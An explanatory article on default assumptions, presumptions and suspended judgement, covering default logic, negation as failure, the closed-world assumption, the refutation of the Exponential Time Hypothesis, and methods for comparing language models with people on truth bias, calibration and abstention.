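# How AI reasoners and people handle default assumptions, presumed truth and open questions

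## What are default assumptions and open questions, and how do people handle them?

A default assumption is a claim that someone accepts because things are normally that way, without checking the case at hand. A person who hears that a friend keeps a bird assumes that it can fly, until they learn that it is a kiwi. An open question is one that a person has considered but not settled. People rarely have complete information, so they need both, and so does any computer program that answers questions. If a railway timetable lists no 6.15 train, a program that uses it must answer either that no such train runs or that the answer is unknown. Logicians, lawyers and philosophers have each written about such choices. Psychologists and computer scientists now also test how language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make these choices, and compare their answers with people's.

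A reasoner can accept a claim, reject it or leave it open. Suppose a library catalogue lists a book as overdue, but Anna, who borrowed it, tells the librarian she returned it on Monday. The librarian can believe her, disbelieve her, or wait to decide until someone has checked the shelves. Philosophers mostly treat disbelieving a claim as believing its opposite, so leaving it open is the exception, and the hardest of the three to define.

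### Defaults, presumptions and presuppositions

Suppose the librarian believes Anna. Books from the slot normally go back on the shelf within a day, so the librarian concludes that this one is on the shelf. This is a default inference, a conclusion that someone draws because things are normally so and withdraws if an exception appears. If the librarian learns that the book had a torn spine and went for repair, they give up the conclusion about this book but keep the generalisation about returned books, which already allowed for exceptions. Linguists call such a generalisation a generic.

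Mathematical proof is monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. If all whales are mammals and Moby is a whale, then Moby is a mammal, whatever else we learn about Moby. In non-monotonic reasoning, new information can remove a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) gives the example of a person who sees wet streets and infers rain, then remembers that the street cleaners come today and notices that the rooftops are dry. A valid proof never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, but a default inference can, so it shows at most that its conclusion holds plausibly or typically. People were withdrawing conclusions long before logicians wrote formal rules for defaults. Sometimes they did so without learning anything new, because they noticed that two things they already accepted did not fit together.

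Now suppose the library has a policy: a reader who reports having returned a book owes no fine unless staff find good evidence that the book wasn't returned. The policy creates a presumption, a claim that people treat as true until someone brings enough evidence against it. A librarian who privately doubts Anna must still waive the fine. Richard Whately, the nineteenth-century archbishop from whom most modern accounts start, held that a presumed claim stands until someone gives a sufficient reason against it. *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) reports that he denied that a presumption meant "a preponderance of probability in its favour".

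The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit turned this into a rule, which *Legal argumentation, constitutional interpretation and presumption of constitutionality* quotes: given one fact, proceed as if another were true, unless or until you have sufficient reason to believe that it is not. On her account, the rule applies to someone who has to act but lacks the information to decide, like a librarian who must either charge Anna or not. A bystander in the queue doesn't have to act and can reserve judgement. The need to act doesn't determine which presumption to adopt. The library could just as well presume that its catalogue is right, so its choice needs a separate justification, which might be evidence (most readers tell the truth), fairness (fining an honest reader is worse than letting off a dishonest one) or mere procedure.

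According to Godden and Walton, removing a presumption normally takes less evidence than proving the opposite, and once the presumption has gone, the claim is back in dispute. If staff discover that Anna has twice before reported returning books that later turned up at her home, they may stop presuming in her favour, but they have not shown that she kept this one.

A presupposition is a claim that someone takes for granted in a question or statement without asserting it. If the librarian asks Anna, "Have you stopped returning books late?", she concedes that she used to return them late whether she answers "yes" or "no". In *Common Ground*, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker describes presupposing as taking something for granted, or at least acting as if one does, as background that everyone in the conversation shares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists many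 ordinary words that introduce presuppositions, including "stop", "know", "before" and "the". It also gives a test: a presupposition usually survives when a speaker negates the sentence or turns it into a question, whereas what the sentence asserts does not. Listeners mostly accept presuppositions. Someone who overhears the librarian and knows nothing about Anna will probably conclude that she has a history of late returns, an adjustment linguists call accommodation. To resist the presupposition, Anna has to object to the question instead of answering "yes" or "no", for example by saying, "I have never returned one late."

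### Suspended judgement

In *Suspended Judgment*, the philosopher Jane Friedman (2013) argued, mainly by counterexample, that leaving a question open takes more than having no belief either way. Cave dwellers had no belief about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they had not suspended judgement about it, because they could not understand the question. Even people who understand a claim may not have suspended judgement about it. Most people understand the claim that Charles de Gaulle took a walk along the Seine on 24 July 1967, but until they read it, they do not believe it, disbelieve it or suspend judgement about it, because they have never considered it.

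Perhaps suspending judgement also requires having considered the question. Friedman imagines two readers who wonder whether her mother served on the jury at a bank robbery trial in late 1970. One sees that there is nothing to go on and suspends judgement. The other starts to think about it, but the plumber interrupts and the reader never returns to the question. Both have considered it and neither has a belief, yet they seem to be in different states of mind. Suspending judgement can't be defined as deliberately resisting belief either, because someone terrified of spiders may refuse to think about whether spiders see well and have no stake in the answer. Friedman concluded that suspending judgement is an attitude of its own, a kind of settled indecision about which answer is true. On this view, an agnostic has a roughly neutral opinion on whether God exists.

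Suspended judgement need not be perfectly neutral. It clearly differs from low confidence, since a person who gives rain a 5 per cent chance is close to rejecting the claim that it will rain. Middling confidence seems closer to suspended judgement, but it has to cover a range wider than exactly 50 per cent. In *Suspending Belief in Credal Accounts*, del Rio (2022) points out that in a large lottery with one more winning ticket than losing tickets, a ticket-holder should be slightly more than 50 per cent confident of winning and should still, very plausibly, leave the matter open.

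Del Rio adopts an argument from Friedman that widens the range much further. In it, a person has no evidence about ten unrelated claims and gives each a probability of one half. The probability that all ten are true is then about 0.001, and the probability that at least one is true is about 0.999. Friedman argues that if it is reasonable to suspend judgement on each claim, it is also reasonable to suspend on "all of them" and "at least one of them", since the person has no evidence about those either. With more claims, the two probabilities get arbitrarily close to 0 and 1. Any level of confidence short of certainty would then be compatible with an open question, and if every level had to count as either belief or suspension, only certainty could count as belief. Del Rio finds that absurd, since people believe that their car is where they parked it without being certain of it. The weak point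 is the step from the ten claims to "at least one of them", because someone could reply that a probability of 0.999 is a good reason to believe it even without evidence. Even without that step, the lottery shows that a probability of one half is not what makes a question open.

Friedman has since refined the view in *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude* (2024). She observes that people believe *that* something is so but suspend judgement about *whether* it is so, or about who did it, or what it is made of. A person who has never heard of sulphur cannot entertain the thought that the earth's core is made of sulphur, but can still leave open what the core is made of. On Friedman's account, this person's attitude is towards the question, not a list of possible answers. She uses the term "null state" for the condition of someone who neither believes an answer nor has suspended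 judgement.

More controversially, Friedman holds that suspending judgement always involves some interest in the answer. The philosopher Matt McGrath objects with the case of a manager who must decide whether to dismiss an employee and expects better evidence next week. Afraid of jumping to a conclusion, the manager stops being curious about the matter until then. McGrath would say that this manager is still suspending judgement; Friedman replies that someone with no interest left has gone back to the null state. Her reply is consistent, but it is hard to see what observation would settle the disagreement. In *Being neutral* McGrath instead distinguishes agnosticism, inquiry and suspension of judgement, and counts only agnosticism as a genuine attitude of the same family as belief. Friedman has since changed her verdict on the reader with the plumber. She now thinks that anyone wondering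 about a question has already suspended judgement on it, so suspension comes at the start of an inquiry and not only when the inquirer gives up. Both philosophers still agree that having no view differs from having considered a question and left it open.

A claim is unresolved when the available evidence neither establishes nor refutes it, whatever anyone thinks about it. A person abstains when they decline to give a definite answer because the evidence, or the question, does not support one. Abstaining is different from suspending judgement. A quiz contestant who has no idea may guess anyway, and so suspends judgement without abstaining. People can also abstain when they are not undecided, because they reject what the question assumes. Asked whether the present King of France is bald, most people would want to say that there is no such king.

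### What people do, what they ought to do and what institutions require

"How people handle an open question" can mean at least three things. It can mean what people are observed to do. Psychologists report, for instance, that people lean towards believing what others tell them, which is known as truth bias. It can also mean what people ought to do to be rational. Under evidentialism, a well-known norm that Friedman quotes from Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, a belief is justified when the evidence supports believing better than it supports disbelieving or suspending judgement. Finally, it can mean what an institution requires of the people who act for it, whatever they themselves think.

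In a criminal trial, what people must presume can differ from what they may rationally believe and from what they actually do. Courts presume that an accused person is innocent. Godden and Walton give the argumentation theorist Hans Hansen's reconstruction of the inference: everyone accused of a crime is to be presumed innocent until proven guilty; Olsen stands accused; so there is a presumption that Olsen is innocent. A juror who has heard all the evidence might think it about 80 per cent likely that Olsen did it. Some accounts of rational belief would allow this juror to believe that Olsen is guilty, but the court's rule still requires an acquittal, because 80 per cent leaves a reasonable doubt. What real jurors do in that position cannot be inferred from either the rule or those accounts.

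The presumption assigns the burden of proof, which is the duty to give adequate reasons or lose the point. In a criminal trial, the prosecution carries this burden. In most civil cases, the claimant carries it but has to meet a lower standard, showing only that the claim is more likely true than not. In both kinds of case, the rule determines the outcome when the evidence doesn't establish what happened.

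People say "the burden of proof is on you" in ordinary conversation too, but the nineteenth-century logician Alfred Sidgwick doubted that courtroom rules about the burden carry over. He argued that outside a court no authority decides which side has the presumption, and the only penalty for getting it wrong is failing to convince the audience. Telling someone in an everyday argument that they have the burden of proof is therefore closer to asking a favour than to enforcing a duty. Everyday presumptions may still exist, but Sidgwick's objection means that a courtroom rule is poor evidence of how people talk, or should talk, anywhere else.

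In science, the default assumption is the null hypothesis, usually the claim that a treatment has no effect or that two groups do not differ. Researchers work out how often chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as theirs if the null hypothesis were true, and by a common convention they reject it only when the figure is below 5 per cent. If 12 of 20 patients recover on a new drug and 9 of 20 on a dummy pill, researchers would not reject the null hypothesis, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in close to half of such trials. If the figures were 1,200 of 2,000 and 900 of 2,000, the proportions would be the same, but researchers would reject it. The small trial may have had too few patients to detect a real benefit, so it does not show that the drug is useless. A careful scientist would leave the question open, but a regulator has to make a decision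 and would refuse the licence.

### Language models and how developers train them

A language model is a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until it has produced an answer. In pretraining, the first stage, developers adjust the numbers so that the model better predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. This stage doesn't check whether the writing is true, so a falsehood that people repeat often enough is a good prediction. In preference training, people (or another model in their place) compare answers to the same request, and developers adjust the model towards the kind of answer that was preferred. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system according to rewards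 for what it produces. Developers often use it within preference training, where the reward is a score that estimates what people would like. They also use it as a separate stage, where the reward usually depends on something a program can check, such as whether a sum is right or code passes its tests.

A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, largely by rewarding answers that can be checked. In those steps, the model can draw a default conclusion, find an exception and withdraw the conclusion before the user sees a reply. The rewards also have a good deal of influence on whether the model ever replies "I don't know". If a right answer gets one point, and a wrong answer and an abstention both get zero, guessing never scores worse than leaving the question open.

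## How do logic-based systems represent defaults, absence and the unknown?

Programs that reason from explicit rules are much older than language models. Their designers had to decide in advance what a program should conclude when a rule has exceptions, when its records lack the relevant information, or when it cannot settle a question. Because they wrote these decisions down as rules, anyone can work out by hand what the program will conclude.

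### Default rules

The computer scientist Raymond Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, proposed a formal logic for default inferences, in which each rule has three parts. The prerequisite is something the reasoner must already accept. The justification is something that must be consistent with everything the reasoner accepts. The conclusion is what the reasoner may then add. The rule for "birds fly" looks like this:

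Bird(x) : Flies(x) / Flies(x)

The rule means that if x is a bird, and nothing known rules out that x flies, the reasoner concludes that x flies. The reasoner needs no evidence for the justification, that x flies, and only has to check that nothing contradicts it. A short rule can therefore allow for penguins, ostriches and kiwis without listing them.

Reiter used the term "extension" for a complete set of beliefs that the facts and defaults support. The search for an extension starts with the facts. Each step applies a default whose prerequisite holds and whose justification is still consistent with the beliefs so far, then adds its conclusion and whatever follows logically. This repeats until no default adds anything. The result is an extension only if no later step has contradicted the justification of a default applied earlier.

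Suppose the only fact is that Tweety is a bird. The default's prerequisite holds and nothing contradicts "Tweety flies", so the reasoner adds it. No other default applies, so the single extension contains "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety flies". Suppose we then add the facts that Tweety is a penguin, all penguins are birds, and no penguin flies. Ordinary logic now implies that Tweety does not fly. The default's prerequisite still holds, but its justification contradicts the facts, so the default no longer applies. The new extension contains "Tweety does not fly" instead of "Tweety flies". The logic is non-monotonic because adding facts removed a conclusion.

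This case was easy because "no penguin flies" has no exceptions. If the reasoner knows only that penguins *normally* don't fly, two defaults conflict, and nothing in Reiter's basic logic favours the one about penguins. Logicians can rank the more specific rule higher or add "and x is not a penguin" to the justification of the rule about birds. The second repair works, but it brings back part of the list of exceptions that defaults were meant to avoid.

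Specificity cannot settle every conflict between defaults. The standard example is the Nixon diamond, named for the shape of its diagram. Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. One default is that Quakers are pacifists, and the other is that Republicans are not. At the start, both defaults apply. If the reasoner applies the Quaker rule first, it adds "Nixon is a pacifist" to the set, which contradicts the justification of the Republican rule and blocks it. The result is one extension. If the reasoner starts with the Republican rule, it adds "Nixon is not a pacifist", which blocks the Quaker rule and produces a second extension. Both extensions are legitimate, even though they contradict each other.

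A sceptical reasoner accepts only what appears in every extension, so it concludes nothing about whether Nixon was a pacifist. A credulous reasoner picks one extension and reasons from it. As with presumptions, someone who has to act may need to pick a side, but the two default rules give no reason to prefer one side over the other.

The sceptical reasoner also concludes nothing about whether Nixon liked opera, because no rule mentions it. A program that reports only its sceptical conclusions therefore outputs nothing both when rules conflict and when no rule applies. A program that keeps both extensions can distinguish the two cases. This is a little like Friedman's distinction between a question someone has considered and left open and one they have never considered.

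Some sets of defaults have no extension. University of Groningen's *Reiter's logic for default reasoning* defines an extension using a guessed set of beliefs, S. A second set is then built, the smallest one that contains the facts and their logical consequences, together with the conclusion of every default that applies. A default applies if its prerequisite is in the set being built and S does not contradict its justification. S is an extension if the resulting set equals S. For example, suppose the only default has no prerequisite, the justification "the alarm is on" and the conclusion "the alarm is off". If S leaves out "the alarm is off", the default applies and adds it. If S includes it, the default is blocked and nothing else supports it. The resulting set differs from S in both cases, so there is no extension. This can't happen when every default has the same justification and conclusion,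 as the rules for birds and for Nixon do.

### What a missing record means

Suppose a library's records list Anna and Ben as having overdue books, but not Carla. Under the closed-world assumption, whatever is not recorded or derivable counts as false, so Carla has no overdue book. Under the open-world assumption, it stays unknown, so she may have one. A local closed-world assumption treats only part of the record as complete. If the library treats its list as complete for its own books but not for those of the university next door, Carla has no overdue book from the library but may have one from the university.

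The closed-world assumption can produce a contradiction. Suppose the staff know that either Anna or Ben took the atlas, but not which. The record doesn't imply that Anna took it, so a simple closed-world rule adds that she did not. It adds the same for Ben, which contradicts the fact that one of them took it. Reiter's first formal version of the assumption in 1978 had this problem. Later versions leave both claims open in such cases.

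Logic programming languages such as Prolog put a similar assumption inside their rules. In this program, the sign ":-" means "if" and a comma between conditions means "and":

```
fine(X) :- overdue(X), not returned(X).
overdue(anna).
overdue(ben).
returned(ben).
```

Under negation as failure, a logic program counts "not X" as true when it has run out of rules and facts to try and has not proved X. Suppose a library program fines anyone whose book is overdue and not returned. Anna's book is overdue and the program cannot prove that she returned it, so it charges her. Ben owes nothing, because the program can prove that he returned his book. If a librarian adds the line `returned(anna)`, Anna's fine disappears. The computer scientist Keith Clark showed in 1978 that such answers are logically correct if each list of facts and rules is a full definition. Before the librarian adds that line,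 this means that someone has returned a book *if and only if* they are Ben.

The program also presumes against Anna, although the library's policy presumes in her favour, because it charges a fine unless someone has recorded the book's return. To follow the policy, a programmer needs a second kind of negation, called strong negation, which holds only when the program can prove that a claim is false. John McCarthy illustrated the difference with a school bus at a railway crossing. Under negation as failure, the bus may cross if the driver has no information about a train, whereas under strong negation the driver must know that no train is coming.

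Negation as failure gets harder when rules depend on each other's failure. Here is the Nixon diamond as a program, with "hawk" for someone who is not a pacifist:

```
pacifist :- quaker, not hawk.
hawk :- republican, not pacifist.
quaker.
republican.
```

Suppose a Prolog program has two rules: Nixon is a pacifist if it can't prove he is a hawk, and he is a hawk if it can't prove he is a pacifist. Asked whether he is a pacifist, the program loops forever, because to prove either claim it must first fail to prove the other. In 1988 Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz proposed a test that avoids the loop. The test starts with a guess about which claims are true. It deletes every rule that contains "not" followed by a claim in the guess, then removes the "not" conditions from the remaining rules. If those rules prove exactly the claims in the guess, the guess is a stable model.

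One possible guess is that Nixon is a Quaker, a Republican and a pacifist. This guess removes the hawk rule, which requires "not pacifist". It also removes the condition "not hawk" from the pacifist rule, leaving "pacifist if Quaker". The remaining program derives Quaker, Republican and pacifist, which matches the guess. The guess with "hawk" in place of "pacifist" also matches what its remaining program derives. A guess with neither fails because both rules remain and produce both claims. A guess with both fails because it removes both rules, leaving neither claim with any support. The program therefore has exactly two stable models, which correspond to the two extensions in Reiter's logic.

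Programmers use this method, known as answer set programming, for puzzles and timetables, where each stable model is one solution. Another method, the well-founded semantics, labels each claim true, false or unknown, and here it labels both "pacifist" and "hawk" unknown. It is more cautious than sceptical reasoning. Suppose we add that pacifists have strong political views and that hawks do too. Both stable models then contain "Nixon has strong political views", so a sceptical reasoner accepts it. The well-founded semantics still labels it unknown, because every way of deriving it depends on an unknown claim.

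### Databases and web ontologies

Ordinary databases mostly assume a closed world, as Prolog does. Web ontologies, which are formal descriptions of a subject that programs on different sites can share, assume an open one. Definitions in *Towards A More Reasonable Semantic Web* (Doing and Wisnesky, 2024) help explain the difference. A relational database, which stores data in tables, is treated as a model, meaning a miniature world in which every fully specified statement is either true or false. Data in RDF and OWL, two standard languages for ontologies, is treated as a theory, meaning a set of statements from which others may follow. A theory can leave a statement open by implying neither it nor its opposite. This suits the web, where the author of one page cannot know what other pages will add.

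The difference affects what happens when a record looks incomplete. Suppose every library member must have a guarantor and Anna's entry names none. A database with that rule would reject the entry, while an OWL program would accept it and infer that Anna has an unnamed guarantor. Databases can do something similar with a procedure called the chase, which adds a placeholder when a rule requires something the tables lack. Doing and Wisnesky recommend the chase for combining data from many sources.

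Even a database cannot treat everything it doesn't record as false. A request for everyone who is *not* a father has no fixed answer until someone specifies who "everyone" includes, and database theorists exclude such requests from the standard query language. Most databases also have a special entry, "null", for a missing value. If Anna's return date is null, her loan will not appear in a search for books returned before Tuesday or in a search for books *not* returned before Tuesday, because the database evaluates both conditions as unknown and shows only the rows where a condition is true.

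### Solvers and proof assistants

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver looks for values that make a set of conditions true. Engineers use it to find faults in software. To check that a program never divides by zero, they ask the solver for an input that would make the divisor zero. The answer "unsatisfiable" means no such input exists. "Satisfiable" means one does, and the solver can usually supply it. "Unknown" means the solver stopped before it established either, perhaps because it ran out of time. For some kinds of arithmetic, including equations that multiply unknown whole numbers together, no algorithm can settle every case.

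A solver answers "unknown" when its search ends without settling the claim, though another solver might settle it in a second. An engineer who reads "unknown" as "no such input exists" is using negation as failure, which is unsafe here because the search was incomplete.

A proof assistant such as Lean checks proofs that people or other programs have written in a formal language. It accepts a theorem only in the form "if these hypotheses hold, this conclusion follows", and it cannot mark a theorem as "probably true". It can also list the axioms on which a proof relies. An author who cannot yet prove a step can fill the gap with the word `sorry`, which Lean then lists as an extra axiom.

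Lean also requires proofs of steps that mathematicians take for granted. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes a short proof about algorithms that make random choices. One step needs n^k × 2^(−n) to be less than 1, where n is the length of the input and k is a fixed number. For k = 3, this fails at n = 9 and holds from n = 10 onwards. People ignore the short inputs on paper, but have to deal with them separately in Lean. Another step relies on a computer being able to carry out a few simple operations on strings of 0s and 1s quickly. This was so obvious that Fortnow had not mentioned it when he published the proof in 2025, but he found it much more complicated to formalise than the main argument.

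Lean checks that a conclusion follows from its hypotheses, but not whether the hypotheses are true. If someone refutes a hypothesis H, a Lean proof that assumes H remains valid but no longer gives a reason to believe its conclusion. Computer scientists ran into this problem in October 2026, mostly with proofs on paper.

### When the Exponential Time Hypothesis fell

In the 3-SAT problem, a computer must decide whether any combination of values for n true-or-false variables meets every condition in a list. Each condition offers three options, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and at least one must hold. Trying all combinations takes about 2^n steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. If c were 0.1, every ten extra variables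 would double this minimum.

Most specialists believed ETH, though nobody could prove it. Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, drafted the reasons two years before the refutation and published them there in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Many people had looked for a faster algorithm and failed, which he thought worth noting but did not count as mathematical evidence. Otherwise he had only his own opinion. He had a better argument for the more famous conjecture that P ≠ NP, because a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would also give fast algorithms for every problem in a huge class. No comparable theorem supported ETH. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), on the same blog, Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident of such assumptions, including SETH, a stronger version of ETH, but that computer scientists were unlikely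 to disprove them soon.

This reasoning resembles negation as failure, because people had searched for a fast algorithm, found none, and assumed that none existed. Unlike the library program, they stated the assumption in their theorems, usually with the words "assuming ETH", so others could later work out which results depended on it.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm that refuted ETH, and Anthropic soon released its own. In the new running time, the exponent grows like n × log log n / √(log n), which eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. Because SETH implies ETH, this also refuted SETH. Two days later, Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) listed simpler proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, and a month later Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported another. OpenAI also supplied a Lean proof. Proof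 checkers don't verify that a formal statement expresses what its author meant, so Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, compared the Lean statement with the intended result. He found that it expresses the result correctly, with a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute ETH.

Fortnow gave three examples of results that had depended on ETH or SETH. The falsity of those assumptions affects the results differently, but he pointed out that it does not by itself make them false.

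The first was that finding the largest clique in a network of n points, meaning the largest group in which every point is joined to every other, takes exponential time in n. This has since been refuted. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that the refutation also gives a faster algorithm for finding the largest group in which no two points are joined. Swapping the joined and unjoined pairs turns one problem into the other.

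The second result concerned cliques of a chosen size, k. Checking every group of k points takes roughly n^k steps, and under ETH no algorithm could make the exponent grow more slowly than k. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, describes a new hypothesis, proposed by Szeider, about cliques in square grids. The hypothesis implies the same limit, so the result still has some support.

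The third was that, given n lists of 0s and 1s, no algorithm can determine in much less than n² time whether some pair of lists never has a 1 in the same position. The proof turned problems like 3-SAT into this one, so a faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not by itself give a faster one here. SETH no longer supports the limit, but the limit's status is otherwise unchanged.

Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, went back through the literature to see which limits based on ETH they could save. They estimate that there are hundreds if not thousands of such limits. They replace ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) of 1990, which rules out only algorithms whose exponent grows like the input length raised to a fixed power below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms are not that fast. For 3-SAT on planar networks, which can be drawn without crossing lines, ETH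 ruled out any exponent that grows more slowly than n^0.5. SH still rules out n^0.49, or n^0.4999, but not n^0.5 / log n. Many old results survive with this small loss, but not those that depended on a logarithmic factor, which SH is too coarse to capture.

Molter instead proves seven limits from FPT ≠ W[1], a standard assumption about finding small cliques. In six of them, the excluded exponent has the same form as under ETH, with an extra technical condition. On a smaller scale, *Monotone Local Search* checks the problems in its own tables and finds no faster algorithm for any of them as a result of the refutation. Most of these problems require a connected solution, and the natural way to express that in 3-SAT uses so many variables that the new algorithm no longer helps.

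These replacements are safer because they are weaker claims, but they are still unproved. Anthropic had also found an algorithm for 3SUM, the problem of whether three numbers in a list add up to zero, that takes about n^1.9992 steps, although the accepted conjecture was that no algorithm could do much better than n². Gasarch wryly suggested conjecturing n^1.5 instead, at least until an AI reached n^1.499999. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth for Hyperclique and Orthogonal Vectors* (2026) avoids such assumptions, but it proves limits only for restricted kinds of computation, because current techniques cannot prove them for computers in general.

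Little has changed for people who need to solve 3-SAT problems. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's best version of the algorithm is no better than exhaustive search until the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. ETH was a claim about all sufficiently large inputs, and its failure does not make the inputs people encounter in practice any easier to solve.

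### Truth maintenance systems

Since the 1970s, computer scientists have written programs, called truth maintenance systems or reason maintenance systems, that store each belief with its reasons. EPFL, the Swiss technical university, describes these systems as separating base facts, which can be defeated, from derived facts. Jon Doyle published an influential design in 1979. Johan de Kleer's later version labels each derived belief with every set of assumptions that would be enough to support it.

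If such a system had stored Fortnow's examples and the later repairs, the limit for the largest clique would have had one label, {ETH}. The limit for cliques of size k would have had two, {ETH} and {grid hypothesis}, and the rough limit for planar 3-SAT would have had {ETH} and {SH}. When someone marks ETH as false, the system deletes every set that contains it. The limit for the largest clique then has no support, so the system stops accepting it, but does not mark it false until someone enters the new algorithm. The other two limits stay because each still has one set. If one of the remaining hypotheses later fails, the system repeats the process without anyone rereading a paper.

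Default logic specifies which beliefs a set of facts supports, whereas a truth maintenance system also avoids recalculating everything after each change. Mathematicians had most of the same information, but it was scattered through the opening lines of their theorems, and each group had to look up its own. Where the label was {ETH}, Brunner and colleagues went back to the proofs and showed that a slightly weaker conclusion needed only SH, which a system with only these labels could not have done.

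## How are models and people compared on these points?

The rules of a logic program show in advance how it will treat a missing record. Researchers can't predict a language model's or a person's conclusions this way, so they ask both the same questions and compare the answers. The result depends on what researchers count, which answers they treat as correct and how they word the questions. A poor choice on any of these can make a model look unlike people when it isn't, or hide a real difference.

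### Telling true from false

Suppose a librarian and a chatbot each judge 100 claims by readers that they have returned a book, and half of the claims are true. The simplest measure is the share judged true, which is 70 per cent for the librarian and 30 per cent for the chatbot. The librarian therefore shows a truth bias and the chatbot the opposite, although each judges 60 claims correctly.

| | True statements judged true | False statements judged true | Accuracy | d′ | c |
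|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Librarian | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| Chatbot | 20 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 60% | 0.59 | +0.55 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions about faint sights and sounds. It separates discrimination (d′), the ability to tell true statements from false ones, from the criterion (c), which reflects how much evidence a judge needs before saying "true". Both depend on two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of true statements judged true, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of false statements judged true. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

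d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.6) is 0.25 and z(0.8) is 0.84. The librarian and the chatbot both have a d′ of 0.84 − 0.25, or 0.59. They differ only in c. A negative c means that the judge says "true" readily. Dong and colleagues give a real example of such a pair. On a test of when to use a software tool, the models gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini were about equally accurate, but one rarely used the tool and the other used it most of the time.

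The formulas assume that the evidence varies equally for true and false items. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether three models' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones, and found unequal variation in all 42 conditions. The inequality was more extreme in the two models trained to follow instructions than is typical of human memory. When the variation is unequal, d′ calculated from a single pair of rates shifts with the criterion, so a trusting person and a wary model could get different values even if they discriminate equally well. Researchers can avoid this problem by collecting confidence ratings, which supply several pairs of rates.

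The criterion also depends on what the judge expects. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text, and told them that either 20 or 80 per cent of the texts came from an AI. The higher figure moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In most of the others, the model gave nearly every text the same answer whichever figure it was given. If the instructions in a lie-detection study lead people to expect many lies but give the model no such hint, they may be the only reason the study finds a difference in truth bias.

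### Confidence and abstention

Expected calibration error measures how far stated confidence is from the share of answers that are correct. Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

Suppose Ben and Carla each get 70 of 100 quiz questions right. Ben says he is 70 per cent sure of every answer, so his calibration error is zero, but his confidence doesn't help anyone tell which 30 answers are wrong. Carla says she is 95 per cent sure of 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 50 per cent sure of the other 40, of which 16 are right. Her confidence is 5 points too high on the first group and 10 points too high on the second, so her calibration error, weighted by the number of answers, is 7 points. Her confidence is more useful than Ben's, because someone who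 acts only on the answers she is 95 per cent sure of will be right nine times out of ten.

The Brier score captures some of this advantage. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Ben scores 0.21 and Carla 0.16.

Cacioli argues that calibration error alone misranks models in the same way. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had the lower error, but Mistral-7B-Instruct did better on a version of d′ that allows for unequal variation. The example is not clear-cut, because Cacioli also reports the chance that a model has more confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one, and Llama leads on that measure by 77 per cent to 71. The study measured confidence as the average probability that a model assigned to the words of its answer. People have no equivalent measure, so a fair comparison would have to ask both people and models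 to state their confidence as a number.

Abstention needs two measures, precision and recall. Suppose 40 of 100 questions have no answer, and a model declines 20 questions, 18 of them unanswerable. Its precision is the share of its refusals that were right, 18 out of 20, or 90 per cent. Its recall is the share of unanswerable questions it declined, 18 out of 40, or 45 per cent. A model that declined everything would have a recall of 100 per cent and a precision of 40 per cent. Researchers often combine the two measures in an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. The first model gets 0.60 and the one that never answers gets 0.57, so a useless system can get a respectable F1. In practice, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) reports that precision is close to 100 per cent for most models on most sets of questions, and that the differences are mainly in recall.

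### Matched groups

A model can score well on many items by always treating a missing fact the same way. To guard against this, Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026), in *ClosureBench*, ask the same question about the same facts under an open-world, a closed-world and a local closed-world assumption. If a town library's list of overdue books doesn't mention Carla, and the question is whether she has an overdue book from the university, the right answer is "unknown" under the open-world assumption and "no" under the closed-world one. It is "unknown" under the local closed-world assumption if the list is complete only for the town library's own books. A model that always answers "unknown" gets two of the three items right but scores zero under matched-group scoring, which counts a group only if every version is right. In *ClosureBench*, one fixed strategy gets 70 per cent of all items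 right but none of the groups in which the answer should change.

Dong and colleagues use groups of four cases. In one group, a humidifier and an industrial dehumidifier are each considered for a very dry room and a dangerously wet one. A model that bases its answer on what a humidifier is for, without accounting for the state of the room, will recommend the humidifier in both rooms.

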